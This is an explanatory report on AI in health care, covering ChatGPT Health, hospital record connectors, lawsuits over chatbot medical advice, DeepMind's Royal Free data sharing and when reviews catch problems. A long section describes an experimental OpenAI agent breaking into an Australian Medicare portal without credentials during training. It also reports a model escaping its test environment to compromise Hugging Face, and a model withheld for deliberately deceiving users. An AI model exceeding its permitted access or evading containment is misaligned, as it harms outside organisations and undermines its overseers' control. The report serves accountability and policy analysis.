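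OpenAI said physicians had "extensively tested" the product before the July release, but it did not publish their results. It reported that all its GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks, but this comparison does not show how often any of these models gives dangerous advice. Paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health, while free users got GPT-5.5 Instant. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had not tested either model.

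### Connecting hospital records

OpenAI sells a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to hospitals and other organisations. On 1 September it began letting these customers connect ChatGPT to their Epic record systems. Clinicians can then ask what has changed since a patient's last visit and get a summary with references to the chart. The launch partners included HCA Healthcare, Boston Children's Hospital and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Each organisation must activate the connection and each user must sign in to Epic, according to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*.

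Hospitals can sign a business associate agreement with OpenAI, which brings the work under HIPAA, unlike records that patients connect themselves.

OpenAI published more evidence for this product than it had for the consumer one. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians evaluated responses for 27 clinical uses, such as reviewing medications and handing over patients between staff. Across 4,363 ratings, they judged 99.1% of responses safe. In a separate evaluation with large health datasets, physicians rated the accuracy of more than 93% of responses as "good" or better for each of five data sources.

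The results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the evaluations, and its announcement did not define "safe" or describe the roughly 40 ratings that fell short. A hospital needs to know what counted as a failure, as it did with Pieces Technologies' error rate. The pilot partner, the University of California, San Francisco's health system, said it was also asking its frontline staff to "validate these capabilities in practice".

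On 16 November OpenAI added "computer-use agents", which can operate health care software themselves, according to its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. A clinician can check a summary against the chart before relying on it, and when an agent carries out a task, somebody also has to check what it did.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July, shortly before the company opened Health to American adults. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from going to hospital in 2025 while he was developing blood clots in both lungs. He says it attributed his symptoms to something else for six weeks and used his religious beliefs to gain his trust.

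The pastor's suit against OpenAI makes eight claims, including negligence and violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws, according to *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* by the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the groups representing him. *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (MLex, 2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. These are allegations, and the case has not gone to trial.

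Winters used GPT-4o, an earlier model, in ordinary ChatGPT conversations without connected records, so his case is not evidence about ChatGPT Health. But most early users of Health kept asking their questions in ordinary conversations like his, outside the dedicated space. His conversation also lasted months, whereas the *Nature Medicine* test used single messages and so could not have shown a patient gradually coming to trust a chatbot.

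Others have made related claims. In May the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI over his fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on combining drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). California's courts had already brought together several suits over GPT-4o in San Francisco, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains. In June state attorneys general also subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence, but a subpoena is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

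### Rival products

Anthropic began letting American subscribers connect health records to Claude in January 2026, within days of OpenAI's launch, and Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March. Both said they would not train their models on the connected data. Google had started with a narrower product, a health coach in its Fitbit app, which it previewed to American subscribers in late 2025.

The retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues allows a rough comparison of models from three of these companies. With the original prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave an acceptable answer 86% of the time, compared with 81% for both OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three did poorly on the case of the asthma patient who had no test results. But the researchers tested the models without connected records or the safeguards that each company adds to its health product, so the scores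 don't show which product is safest for patients.

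## What did the breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent show?

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had not released the model and was training and testing it internally on an ordinary research question. Nobody had offered the company any data, whereas people who connect their records to ChatGPT choose to do so, and the Royal Free and Ascension chose to share patient records with Google or its subsidiary.

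The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no sign that the model had read any patient's records. Most of the criticism has been about how the model came to break into a system at all, and why the Australian government did not hear about it for almost three months.

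### A question about skin medicines

The model was experimental, OpenAI did not intend to release it, and it lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. It was working as an agent, which means it could carry out a task over many steps, such as searching a series of websites, without a person directing each step.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI gives its models research questions on many subjects to teach them to find and analyse public information. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

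A reviewer reading that question in advance would have had little reason to object, since it was about published statistics, not anyone's medical history. But the model had trouble finding the answer. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia, and found a way into the non-public part of the system without an account or password.

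Once inside, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file and retrieved aggregate statistics. In September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials (the passwords or keys that let someone into a system). Its public statement later that month also said the model had not accessed individual patients' records, but it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more between the two statements. The difference matters to Services Australia because someone with a system's credentials can sometimes use them to get in again.

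Prime Minister Albanese was also careful, saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe the portal as containing private information but agree that the agent did not access anyone's medical records.

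The breach did little damage partly because of which site the agent happened to get into. The health institute's access controls kept it out, but the Medicare portal's did not. OpenAI's safeguards apparently did not stop it at either site. If the weaker site had stored patients' records, the same behaviour could have exposed them.

OpenAI's models also obtained configuration data and operational logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and reporting settings and aggregate survey results from Victoria's health department. OpenAI said it was unclear whether the Victorian information should have been accessible. By October it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

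The incident at the health institute was a borderline case. OpenAI decided that it did not meet the company's threshold for disclosure, because the material the agents downloaded seemed to be public. But OpenAI also reported unsuccessful attempts to get around the institute's access controls. An agency would probably want to know about such attempts, if only to check that they had failed.

### Why a release review would have missed it

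A review that starts when a company wants to release a product would never have covered this model. Release reviews can have consequences, as when OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model tends to deceive users deliberately. But a company makes that decision after much of the training and testing, and by then an agent with internet access may already have affected people outside the company.

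Before a run, a lab can review the environment, including which outside systems the model can reach and who will notice if it does something it shouldn't. These questions apply even if the task is harmless and the model will never be released to customers. Moving the whole release review earlier would not solve the problem, because a lab learns what a model will do largely by testing it. Labs also have a legitimate reason to let models practise research, since users will ask them to do it.

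The health data checks, such as impact assessments and contracts, would not have helped much either, because hospitals use them when they plan to share records. Nobody at Services Australia or OpenAI was planning to share anything.

### Three months before the government knew

On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. The following timeline is based on those documents and Albanese's announcement.

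| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
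| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public | 97 |

The breach happened between about 4am and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* gives the date as 18 June.

OpenAI seems not to have known about the Medicare breach for the first 54 days, and it learned of it only because of another incident. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* recounts that in July an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations its models had affected, and found the Medicare breach.

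Services Australia had not noticed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that it "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting a breach that it could probably have kept quiet. But because the agency depended on that report, the next delay was more serious.

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach before it told Services Australia. It said it had wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, which is understandable because early findings can be wrong and false alarms waste people's time. But Services Australia's staff confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed, so it had presumably been there throughout the delay. Someone with worse intentions could have found it while OpenAI was completing its account. Kwon told parliament that the company had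 learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

OpenAI had just had a similar problem with a breach of Hugging Face. According to Smalley and Greig, it did not confirm its role until five days after Hugging Face announced the hack.

OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can send cybersecurity tips. The company said that one of its models had found and used a way into the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but called the matter a "security vulnerability". Kwon said that OpenAI's staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This would have been a sensible way for an outside researcher to report a flaw, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already exploited one, so ministers and the officials responsible for national cyber security also needed to know.

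The government then added its own delays. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42am on a Thursday. The agency's cybersecurity team found it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, during what the agency calls a "daily sweep" of the inbox. On Monday the team began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and on Tuesday it confirmed that it was.

The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. Nine days is a long time for an agency whose security centre operates around the clock, though it is less than a third of the time OpenAI had taken.

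A lab that runs agents on the live internet therefore needs to settle practical matters before a run begins, such as whom it will contact if an agent enters someone else's system and how soon. OpenAI took about a month to work this out afterwards, and it still chose the wrong inbox.

### OpenAI's apology and changes

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026). It promised a local task force to respond to incidents and money to improve Australia's cyber defences. Kwon apologised in person before a parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and the Senate cancelled the hearing.

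OpenAI's most concrete change was to block live internet access in the research environments concerned, so models there now read stored copies of web pages. It also expanded its monitoring, and said its current systems would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff urgently. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now report incidents immediately and had a system for intervening when it finds that agents can take unauthorised actions. In November the company announced broader rules on training, internal use and halting jobs.

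Of these, using stored pages is probably the most reliable protection against a repeat, because an agent cannot break into a live website it cannot reach. Monitoring works only if it detects the behaviour and somebody responds in time, and outsiders would find it difficult to check OpenAI's statement that it would now catch a similar breach. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, told Smalley and Greig that developers should not rely on a system to contain itself, and called for strong isolation and independent enforcement.

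In October OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search for earlier incidents and using about 7,000 dedicated chips to go through some 50 petabytes of data. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended. These figures suggest a serious effort, and also that it is much harder to reconstruct what agents did months ago than to watch them at the time.

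Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The suggestion was reasonable, because criminals can use AI agents too, and a portal that one agent entered by accident would be an easy target for an agent sent deliberately. But the portal's weak security does not excuse OpenAI for its agent's breach.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had also compromised at least three organisations. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

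### New laws and existing ones

The government also commissioned a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", though it called the company's engagement since then constructive. It was also fairly critical of the government, finding that officials had tested their procedures against malicious attacks but had not designed them to recognise an incident like this one. Because officials were unsure whether the incident was new, they did not consider its wider implications early on.

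On 10 November ministers released the review's 18 recommendations and said they had accepted them all. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers plan a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that break mandatory safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

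A reporting deadline would have shortened the month between OpenAI's internal record and its email. If the deadline ran from discovery, it would not have shortened the previous 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the incident. Reporting rules therefore work much better if companies must also monitor what their agents do during training.

Whether OpenAI committed a crime is still unclear. In September, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. In November, Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

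The review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would avoid arguments about whether anyone at the company had meant to break in. OpenAI says nobody did. In a case like the Medicare breach, prosecutors might still struggle to show that the conduct was harmful, since Albanese described the breach's direct implications as minor. They could more easily question whether it was reasonable to give an experimental model live internet access without the usual safeguards.

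Companies may also be overlooking laws they already have to follow. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said AI companies calling for more regulation may not "know the extent to which they are regulated already". She saw "a bit of a disregard" for existing frameworks, including cybersecurity rules she considered directly relevant to frontier labs. She was talking about the industry in general, and her office does not appear to have published a finding on the Medicare breach. It may have limited grounds for one if the agent accessed no personal information. The reporting duty that the review asked the government to consider would cover such a case, because it would apply to misbehaving models and to cyber incidents involving agents even if no personal data were exposed.

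## Why did companies and hospitals say they had to move quickly?

The companies and hospitals that used patients' records talked about preventable deaths and what doctors had asked for, and rarely said outright that they were in a hurry. DeepMind came closest to admitting haste. On the day in July 2017 when the ICO ruled against the Royal Free, Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, wrote that in their "determination to achieve quick impact" they had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data.

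Powles and Hodson, who criticized DeepMind, used the slogan "move fast and break things" to describe technology startups in general. They said that both DeepMind and the Royal Free's clinicians were interested in moving fast, and summed up the thinking as "the faster we move, the more lives we can save". They did not quote anyone at DeepMind or the trust as saying either phrase.

### The reasons they gave

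**They said patients were dying preventably.** Suleyman and King began their statement by saying "dozens of people in UK hospitals will die preventably" that day from conditions such as sepsis and acute kidney injury. The previous November, in *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology*, Suleyman (2016) had put the number at 10,000 or more a year, or about 27 a day. But that figure covers every preventable cause of death in hospital, according to the source notes to a Royal Free London (2016) press release, and a kidney app could help with only some of those causes.

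In a 2017 statement, the trust, Royal Free London, used a larger number, saying that up to 40,000 people a year die preventably from "conditions like acute kidney injury". In an earlier press release, it had used 40,000 for all the extra deaths associated with kidney injury, and had said that earlier treatment could prevent a quarter of kidney injury deaths. Many people who die with failing kidneys are already very ill from something else. Still, a quarter of 40,000 is 10,000 deaths a year, which is reason enough to want to move quickly.

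**Clinicians asked for it.** The Royal Free's doctors approached DeepMind, and DeepMind's *Why doesn't Streams use AI?* explains that early meetings with them shifted the company's work there from AI research to the "more urgent problem" of getting alerts to staff. This is good evidence that the app met a real need, but doctors could not give permission on behalf of 1.6 million patients.

**They said it was normal practice.** In a July 2016 letter to the National Data Guardian, the Royal Free Hospital (2016) called testing on live data "both normal practice and a clinical safety requirement". Google and Ascension similarly defended Project Nightingale as ordinary work for a contractor. If a practice is routine and lawful, there is no reason to delay it. However, the National Data Guardian disagreed about the law, and if other hospitals were testing software on the same legal basis, they may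 have had the same problem.

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it pointed out how many people were already asking ChatGPT about their health. Holding back a health product would not have stopped them. This is a strong argument for making the answers safer quickly, but a weaker one for inviting people to connect their medical records, which increases how much they share and perhaps how much they trust the answers.

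**An institution can benefit from being first.** Powles and Hodson report that the 2016 memorandum between DeepMind and the trust listed a "place at the vanguard of developments" among the trust's reasons for the partnership. The trust's chief executive, David Sloman, said publicly that "we want to lead the way in healthcare technology". Patients benefit from getting a useful tool early, but not from their hospital being the first to have it.

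### What DeepMind admitted

Suleyman and King wrote that they had been "almost exclusively focused on building tools that nurses and doctors wanted" and had not seen that Streams should also be accountable to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote, adding that the 2015 agreement could have been much more detailed, that keeping quiet about the project that year was a mistake, and that they had underestimated people's fears about a well-known technology company working in health.

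They treated the legal failings as the trust's, describing the ICO's findings as "about the Royal Free" and noting that DeepMind had been only a data processor. They reported that the ICO "wasn't satisfied" that the tests had a legal basis, but did not say whether they agreed. They did not mention the number of records or the late privacy impact assessment.

This was accurate about the law, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of the statement. DeepMind had helped draft the agreement, so if it misunderstood the rules because it was in a hurry, that probably contributed to the breaches for which only the trust was legally responsible. The trust, Royal Free London, said it had accepted the ICO's findings.

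The statement also presented DeepMind's timing favorably. Suleyman and King said they had appointed nine independent reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". According to Powles and Hodson, DeepMind announced the reviewers in February 2016, three months after the transfer of records began and two months before the New Scientist story. The reviewers first met in June, after the story was published.

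Suleyman and King's other explanation for the mistakes DeepMind admitted, that they were thinking almost entirely about clinicians, seems more convincing than haste. DeepMind could probably have written a more specific contract and announced the project without losing much time.

### Did Streams save lives?

When the Royal Free trust sent DeepMind the records in November 2015, nobody knew whether the Streams app would help patients. A randomised trial published that year had found that text-message alerts about kidney injury improved neither treatment nor outcomes. Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2017) acknowledged in *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* that it was uncertain whether alerts alone improve care. The trust therefore combined the app with a response team of kidney specialists and critical care nurses, who received the alerts and followed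 a standard treatment protocol.

Researchers led by University College London (UCL) evaluated this combination. They compared the Royal Free Hospital with Barnet General, a hospital in the same trust that did not have the app, before and after the Royal Free introduced it. The period before ran from May 2016 to January 2017, and the period after was 18 weeks from May to September 2017. They calculated the weekly share of patients whose kidney function had recovered by the time they left hospital, meaning that their creatinine was no more than 20% above its usual level. They then checked whether this share changed suddenly, or its trend changed, when the new system began, and whether Barnet had changed too.

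The researchers had chosen kidney recovery as their main outcome in advance, and found no sudden improvement in it. Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, reported the results for emergency patients who arrived with kidney injury. Connell, Raine and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, covered patients who developed it in hospital. The table gives odds ratios for the sudden change at the Royal Free. A ratio of 1 means no change, and the brackets show the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

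| Outcome | Emergency patients | Patients already in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney recovery (above 1 is better) | 1.03 (0.56 to 1.87) | 1.00 (0.58 to 1.71) |
| Death within 30 days (below 1 is better) | 0.44 (0.19 to 1.01) | 1.18 (0.55 to 2.52) |

The ranges are wide, so Streams may have helped or harmed patients in ways the study was too small to detect. The estimate for emergency patients suggests fewer deaths, but it was not statistically significant, and the estimate for other patients suggests more deaths. The trend in kidney recovery among emergency patients improved at the Royal Free, but not significantly more than at Barnet.

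Cardiac arrests fell sharply across the Royal Free, but they also fell at Barnet. The hospital's count left out cardiac arrests in patients with a formal order not to resuscitate. Staff told the researchers that early alerts had prompted conversations about end-of-life care, including whether to attempt resuscitation. If those conversations led to more of these orders, the count would have fallen even if no more patients survived.

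The evidence that Streams made care faster is much better. Among the emergency cases that researchers checked, staff failed to recognise 33 of 266 (12.4%) before the new system and 8 of 242 (3.3%) afterwards. A specialist typically looked at an emergency alert within 11.5 minutes. The researchers had no comparable earlier figure, but doctors had often checked test results in batches at the end of the day. The median time doctors took to stop or adjust drugs that can damage the kidneys fell from 207.5 to 145 minutes. The researchers did not collect these figures at Barnet, so other changes at the Royal Free could explain some of the improvement.

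The new system may also have saved money. The average cost of an admission for patients who developed kidney injury in hospital fell by £2,123 more at the Royal Free than at Barnet, with a plausible range of £222 to £4,024. That figure excludes the cost of the technology, and the researchers estimated that the system would save money overall only if the technology cost less than about £1,600 per admission. They could not fully explain the saving. They thought length of stay was one of the main contributors, but a separate analysis in the same paper found that stays had become longer at both hospitals.

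Connell, Black and colleagues interviewed 19 members of staff for *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)* (2019). One said the app had "definitely saved people's lives", and another thought it saved a couple of hours a day. Others described extra work, anxiety about who was responsible for a patient, and "nonsense alerts" from the national formula. One kidney doctor said doctors had no training to treat some of the mild, early cases the app picked up.

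The publicity overstated the evidence. In February 2017, DeepMind (2017) called the first reports from staff "only early indicators". But that May, about a week into the evaluation period, the trust's head of external affairs wrote that the app was "improving outcomes for our patients" (Royal Free London). When the results came out in July 2019, the trust's chief medical officer said the partnership "has improved the outcomes for patients". Further down in the same press release, Royal Free London acknowledged that the improvements in patients' outcomes were not statistically different from those at Barnet.

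In *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness*, Suleyman and King (2019) reported the faster reviews, fewer missed cases and lower costs, but left out the result for kidney recovery. They also wrote about improving patient outcomes "even further", although the study had not shown that outcomes had improved. To their credit, both co-authored the papers that reported this.

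### How many lives does a delay cost?

Suppose a tool prevents D deaths a month and a review takes m months. If the hospital waits for the review, D × m people die whom the tool would have saved. But if the review has a probability p of finding a fault that would otherwise have killed H people before anyone noticed, it saves p × H lives on average.

If nobody has shown that the tool works, the expected cost of waiting is lower. Let q be the probability that the benefit is real. The review then saves more lives than it costs if:

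p × H > q × D × m

For example, suppose the tool would prevent two deaths a month, and the review takes three months and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would have killed 30 people. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Streams or any other product.

| Situation | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths the review prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is proven | 6 | 3 |
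| There is a 25% chance that the benefit is real | 1.5 | 3 |
| The benefit is proven, but two months of the review overlap with development | 2 | 3 |

If the benefit is proven and everything has to stop for the review, the hospital should skip the review and go ahead. It should not skip the review if the benefit is less than 50% likely to be real, or if most of the review can take place while the company is still building the tool.

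Streams had no proven benefit in 2015, and the later evaluation did not establish that the app prevented any deaths. A delay would also have done little harm at first, because clinicians were not yet using the app.

This calculation undervalues privacy reviews, however, because it counts only deaths. A privacy impact assessment is unlikely to find a fault that would kill someone, so p × H would be close to zero, and the assessment would never justify delaying a tool known to save lives. But patients also have a right to confidentiality. The National Data Guardian's *Communication, expectations, innovation* argues that a "laudable aim" is not enough to make it legal to share identifiable records without asking patients. She also makes the practical point that people need to be able to confide in their doctors, and may lose trust if others use that information in ways they did not expect. Powles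 and Hodson add that a loss of public trust could make later projects harder. That could lead to deaths too, though it would be very difficult to say how many.

### Is it worth waiting?

The best argument for speed is that existing care can be dangerous too. According to *A National audit of the care of patients with acute kidney injury*, a 2009 inquiry found that only half of the patients who died in hospital with kidney injury had received good care. Streams was a fairly modest change, since it used the NHS's own formula. A hospital that spent a year considering it would have kept missing cases of kidney injury.

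Delays can matter even more for other conditions. *A digital diagnostic pathway for heart failure* models a system that cuts the time to diagnosis from 32 weeks to 7, and estimates that the share of patients who die within a year would fall from 9.6% to 7.6%. For a health service with 1,000 such patients a year, introducing the system three months later would lead to about five more deaths. These are only modelled estimates, and the plausible ranges for the two death rates overlap, but they show why a doctor might resent a slow committee.

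Slow access to data for research can do similar harm. DeepMind used de-identified records from over a hundred US Department of Veterans Affairs sites to build a model that predicts kidney injury up to 48 hours early. It correctly predicted nine out of ten cases that became severe enough to require dialysis. If hospitals can use such predictions to prevent kidney failure, each month researchers wait for records delays that benefit. Deaths from such delays are hard to count because nobody can identify the patients an earlier study would have saved. Regulators may therefore give these deaths too little weight, whereas a privacy breach has identifiable victims and makes the news.

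But a hospital can often carry out a review without delaying a project. The ICO called the Royal Free's shortcomings "avoidable" and advised hospitals to assess privacy as soon as practicable when planning a project. The Royal Free had four months between its clinicians' first approach to DeepMind and the transfer of the records. It then left gaps of about seven weeks and three months between its short tests of the app, Streams. It later made the changes that the ICO required while clinicians continued to use the app.

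Postponing a review can also cause delays. According to Powles and Hodson, DeepMind paused its use of Streams in July 2016 until it had registered the app with the MHRA. It could have avoided the interruption by registering before the first tests, whether or not the law required that.

An early review cannot settle whether a tool improves patients' health, because researchers usually have to study it in use. If the NHS had demanded proof of better kidney recovery before any clinician used Streams, nobody could have collected it. The trust handled this well by introducing the app at one hospital and comparing the results with those at another, Barnet. The researchers concluded that they needed longer studies at more hospitals. On the day the results came out, the trust announced that it would introduce the app at Barnet within months, which would end the comparison.

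## Which reviews would have caught these problems in advance?

An early review may delay a hospital's project very little, but it also helps little if it misses the problem. In each of the earlier cases, somebody eventually found the problem, whether a regulator, a journalist, a university researcher or, after the Medicare breach, OpenAI itself. Even a competent review beforehand might have missed these problems, because the people running the projects often did not know which question to ask, which is easier to see in hindsight.

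### Four conditions for catching a fault

A review can prevent a problem only if:

- it happens before the point of no return;
- the reviewers ask the question that would reveal the problem;
- they have the facts they need to answer it;
- they, or someone who listens to them, can stop or change the project.

The point of no return depends on the project. For a data transfer, it comes when the records leave the hospital, because nobody can fully undo a disclosure. For clinical software, it comes when staff start relying on the results, and for an AI agent, it may come as soon as the agent has live internet access.

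Suppose a review has an 80% chance of meeting each condition, given that it has met the ones before it. The chance that it meets all four is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A review that is fairly likely to meet each condition would therefore still miss most problems. To catch 80% of them, it would need about a 95% chance of meeting each of the four conditions. If it cannot meet one, for example because the hospital has already sent the data, it will miss the problem even if it meets the other three.

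A second review with the same odds would raise the chance of catching the problem from 41% to 65%, but only if the two reviews fail independently. Two reviewers who both rely on the hospital's description of its project will probably make the same mistake. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

The table applies the four conditions to the check that came closest to catching the problem in each case.

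| Case | Closest check | In time? | Right question? | Had the facts? | Could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free and DeepMind | The trust's privacy impact assessment | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Project Nightingale | Legal compliance with HIPAA | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flo, GoodRx and BetterHelp | The FTC's investigations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epic's first sepsis model | The University of Michigan's test | No | Yes | Yes | Only at Michigan |
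| UnitedHealth's cost algorithm | The Society of Actuaries' evaluation | No | No | Unclear | No |
| ChatGPT Health | Mount Sinai's triage test | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI's search of old training runs | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Nearly all of these checks came too late, partly because of how the cases became known. A review that quietly stops a bad project does not cause a scandal, so a list of scandals cannot show how often reviews succeed.

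### What an early assessment could have changed at the Royal Free

In October 2016, Britain's National Data Guardian wrote to the Information Commissioner that the Royal Free trust should have carried out a privacy impact assessment at the start of its data sharing, which "would have helped them to identify and mitigate many of the issues" that followed. The Commissioner's office also called the trust's shortcomings "avoidable" when it ruled on the case in 2017.

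The ICO set out four lessons for other hospitals. It said they do not have to choose between privacy and innovation. It also said they should assess privacy as soon as practicable, and commented that the Royal Free's late assessment was "not how things should work". The third lesson was that being able to move a vast data set to the cloud does not mean a hospital should, particularly for a trial. The fourth was that hospitals should know and follow the law, and get advice early from the ICO or an expert.

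An early assessment would probably have exposed several of the faults, because whoever writes one has to list each kind of data and its source. That should have turned up the GPs' blood test results, which the published agreement left out. The assessment also has to explain how patients will find out about the project, and the trust had no good answer. The trust would also have had to justify using five years of records for a few days of testing. Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free* lists the missing assessment as one shortcoming among several, but the trust could have used an assessment to find the others.

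It is less certain that an assessment would have corrected the trust's legal basis. The trust believed that testing the app was direct care, and would presumably have written that in the assessment. The assessment might not have stopped the testing either. Hogan Lovells' *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR's lens* points out that the ICO did not rule out testing with personal data, but wanted hospitals to consider the question more fully in an assessment. With an assessment, the trust would most likely have sent fewer records, sent them later and told patients first.

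Even that would have depended on the Royal Free trust, which would have been reviewing a partnership it wanted. The ICO's four lessons cover when to review a project, what to ask and where to get help, but not who should be able to stop it. The trust also seems to have been slow to change its habits. It signed its replacement contracts with DeepMind on 10 November 2016, but the privacy impact assessment it sent to the National Data Guardian that month was dated 17 November. Staff may have started the assessment before the contracts were signed, but they finished it afterwards.

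The Royal Free trust could also have found the problems by applying for research approval, because people outside the trust could then have refused permission. DeepMind's eye-scan project at Moorfields went through that process. The Royal Free did not apply because it had classed its project as patient care.

The National Data Guardian thought that Streams was a medical device and that the trust should not deploy it until DeepMind had complied with the rules for such devices. Registering the app would have fixed that problem, but it would not have protected the records, which are outside the MHRA's remit.

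A contract review would have been cheaper and probably more useful. An independent lawyer could have seen from the eight-page 2015 agreement that it covered far more than a kidney app. The parties wrote a much better contract once they were under pressure.

Patients could have told the trust whether the project would surprise them, though they could not have judged the contract or the computer security. The National Data Guardian considers patients' expectations central to the duty of confidence, so asking them would have been legally useful as well as courteous. DeepMind held its first public meeting with patients on 20 September 2016, ten months after it began receiving their records.

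### Reviews for the other cases

Ascension's lawyers could determine whether HIPAA allowed Project Nightingale without asking how patients would react to reading about it in the Wall Street Journal. A panel of patients could have told them that in an afternoon, without seeing the contract. But the panel could not have made Ascension disclose the project, and Ascension might have preferred to say nothing.

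A privacy impact assessment might have caught the problems at Flo, GoodRx and BetterHelp, but only if the person filling it in knew what data the software was sending. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 people who work on such assessments. One of them, an American privacy consultant, warned against preliminary forms that only ask whether a project uses personal data, because staff can answer "no" and avoid a full assessment. An employee at Flo might have given that answer in good faith, since the records Flo sent to Facebook did not include names. A question about advertising identifiers would have been harder to answer incorrectly. Recording what the app sends, and doing so again whenever developers change it, would be safer still.

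A privacy review would not have found the weaknesses in Epic's sepsis model, because hospitals were entitled to use the data. Finding them required external validation, ideally with hospitals running the model silently on their own patients before showing staff any alerts. Reviewers also have to choose the right measure of success, which the Society of Actuaries did not do when it reviewed UnitedHealth's algorithm. Before signing a contract with Pieces Technologies, a hospital could have asked how the company counted severe errors.

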